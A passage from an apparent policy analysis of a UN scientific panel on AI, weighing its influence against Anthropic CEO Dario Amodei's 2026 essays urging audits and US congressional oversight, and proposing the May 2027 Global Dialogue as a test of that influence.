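No law or UN resolution from before early December 2026 appears to rely on a finding by the panel. In the United States, political activity has followed the companies' warnings instead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September calling for oversight, and a second on 30 November asking Congress for independent audits and a power to block training or releases. Eleven weeks after the first essay, there were "no new laws, no real enforcement", according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article republished by Ya Libnan.

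If Congress acts in 2027, these appeals will be a strong alternative explanation for anything the panel claims to have achieved. They may also give governments a reason to consult the panel. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones cannot. A legislator who shares this suspicion needs advice from someone who does not sell AI models, although the current US administration is unlikely to seek it from the UN.

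The Global Dialogue in May 2027 will be a better test of the panel's influence than Geneva was. Its co-chairs will consult governments on common understandings, which should produce drafts, and the panel's first comprehensive report is due at the same meeting. If the panel published its findings at least two months before the meeting, governments could use them in those talks. Anyone with drafts from before and after the findings came out could then check which sentences changed, and whether the new wording came from the panel, a company or a position a government already held.
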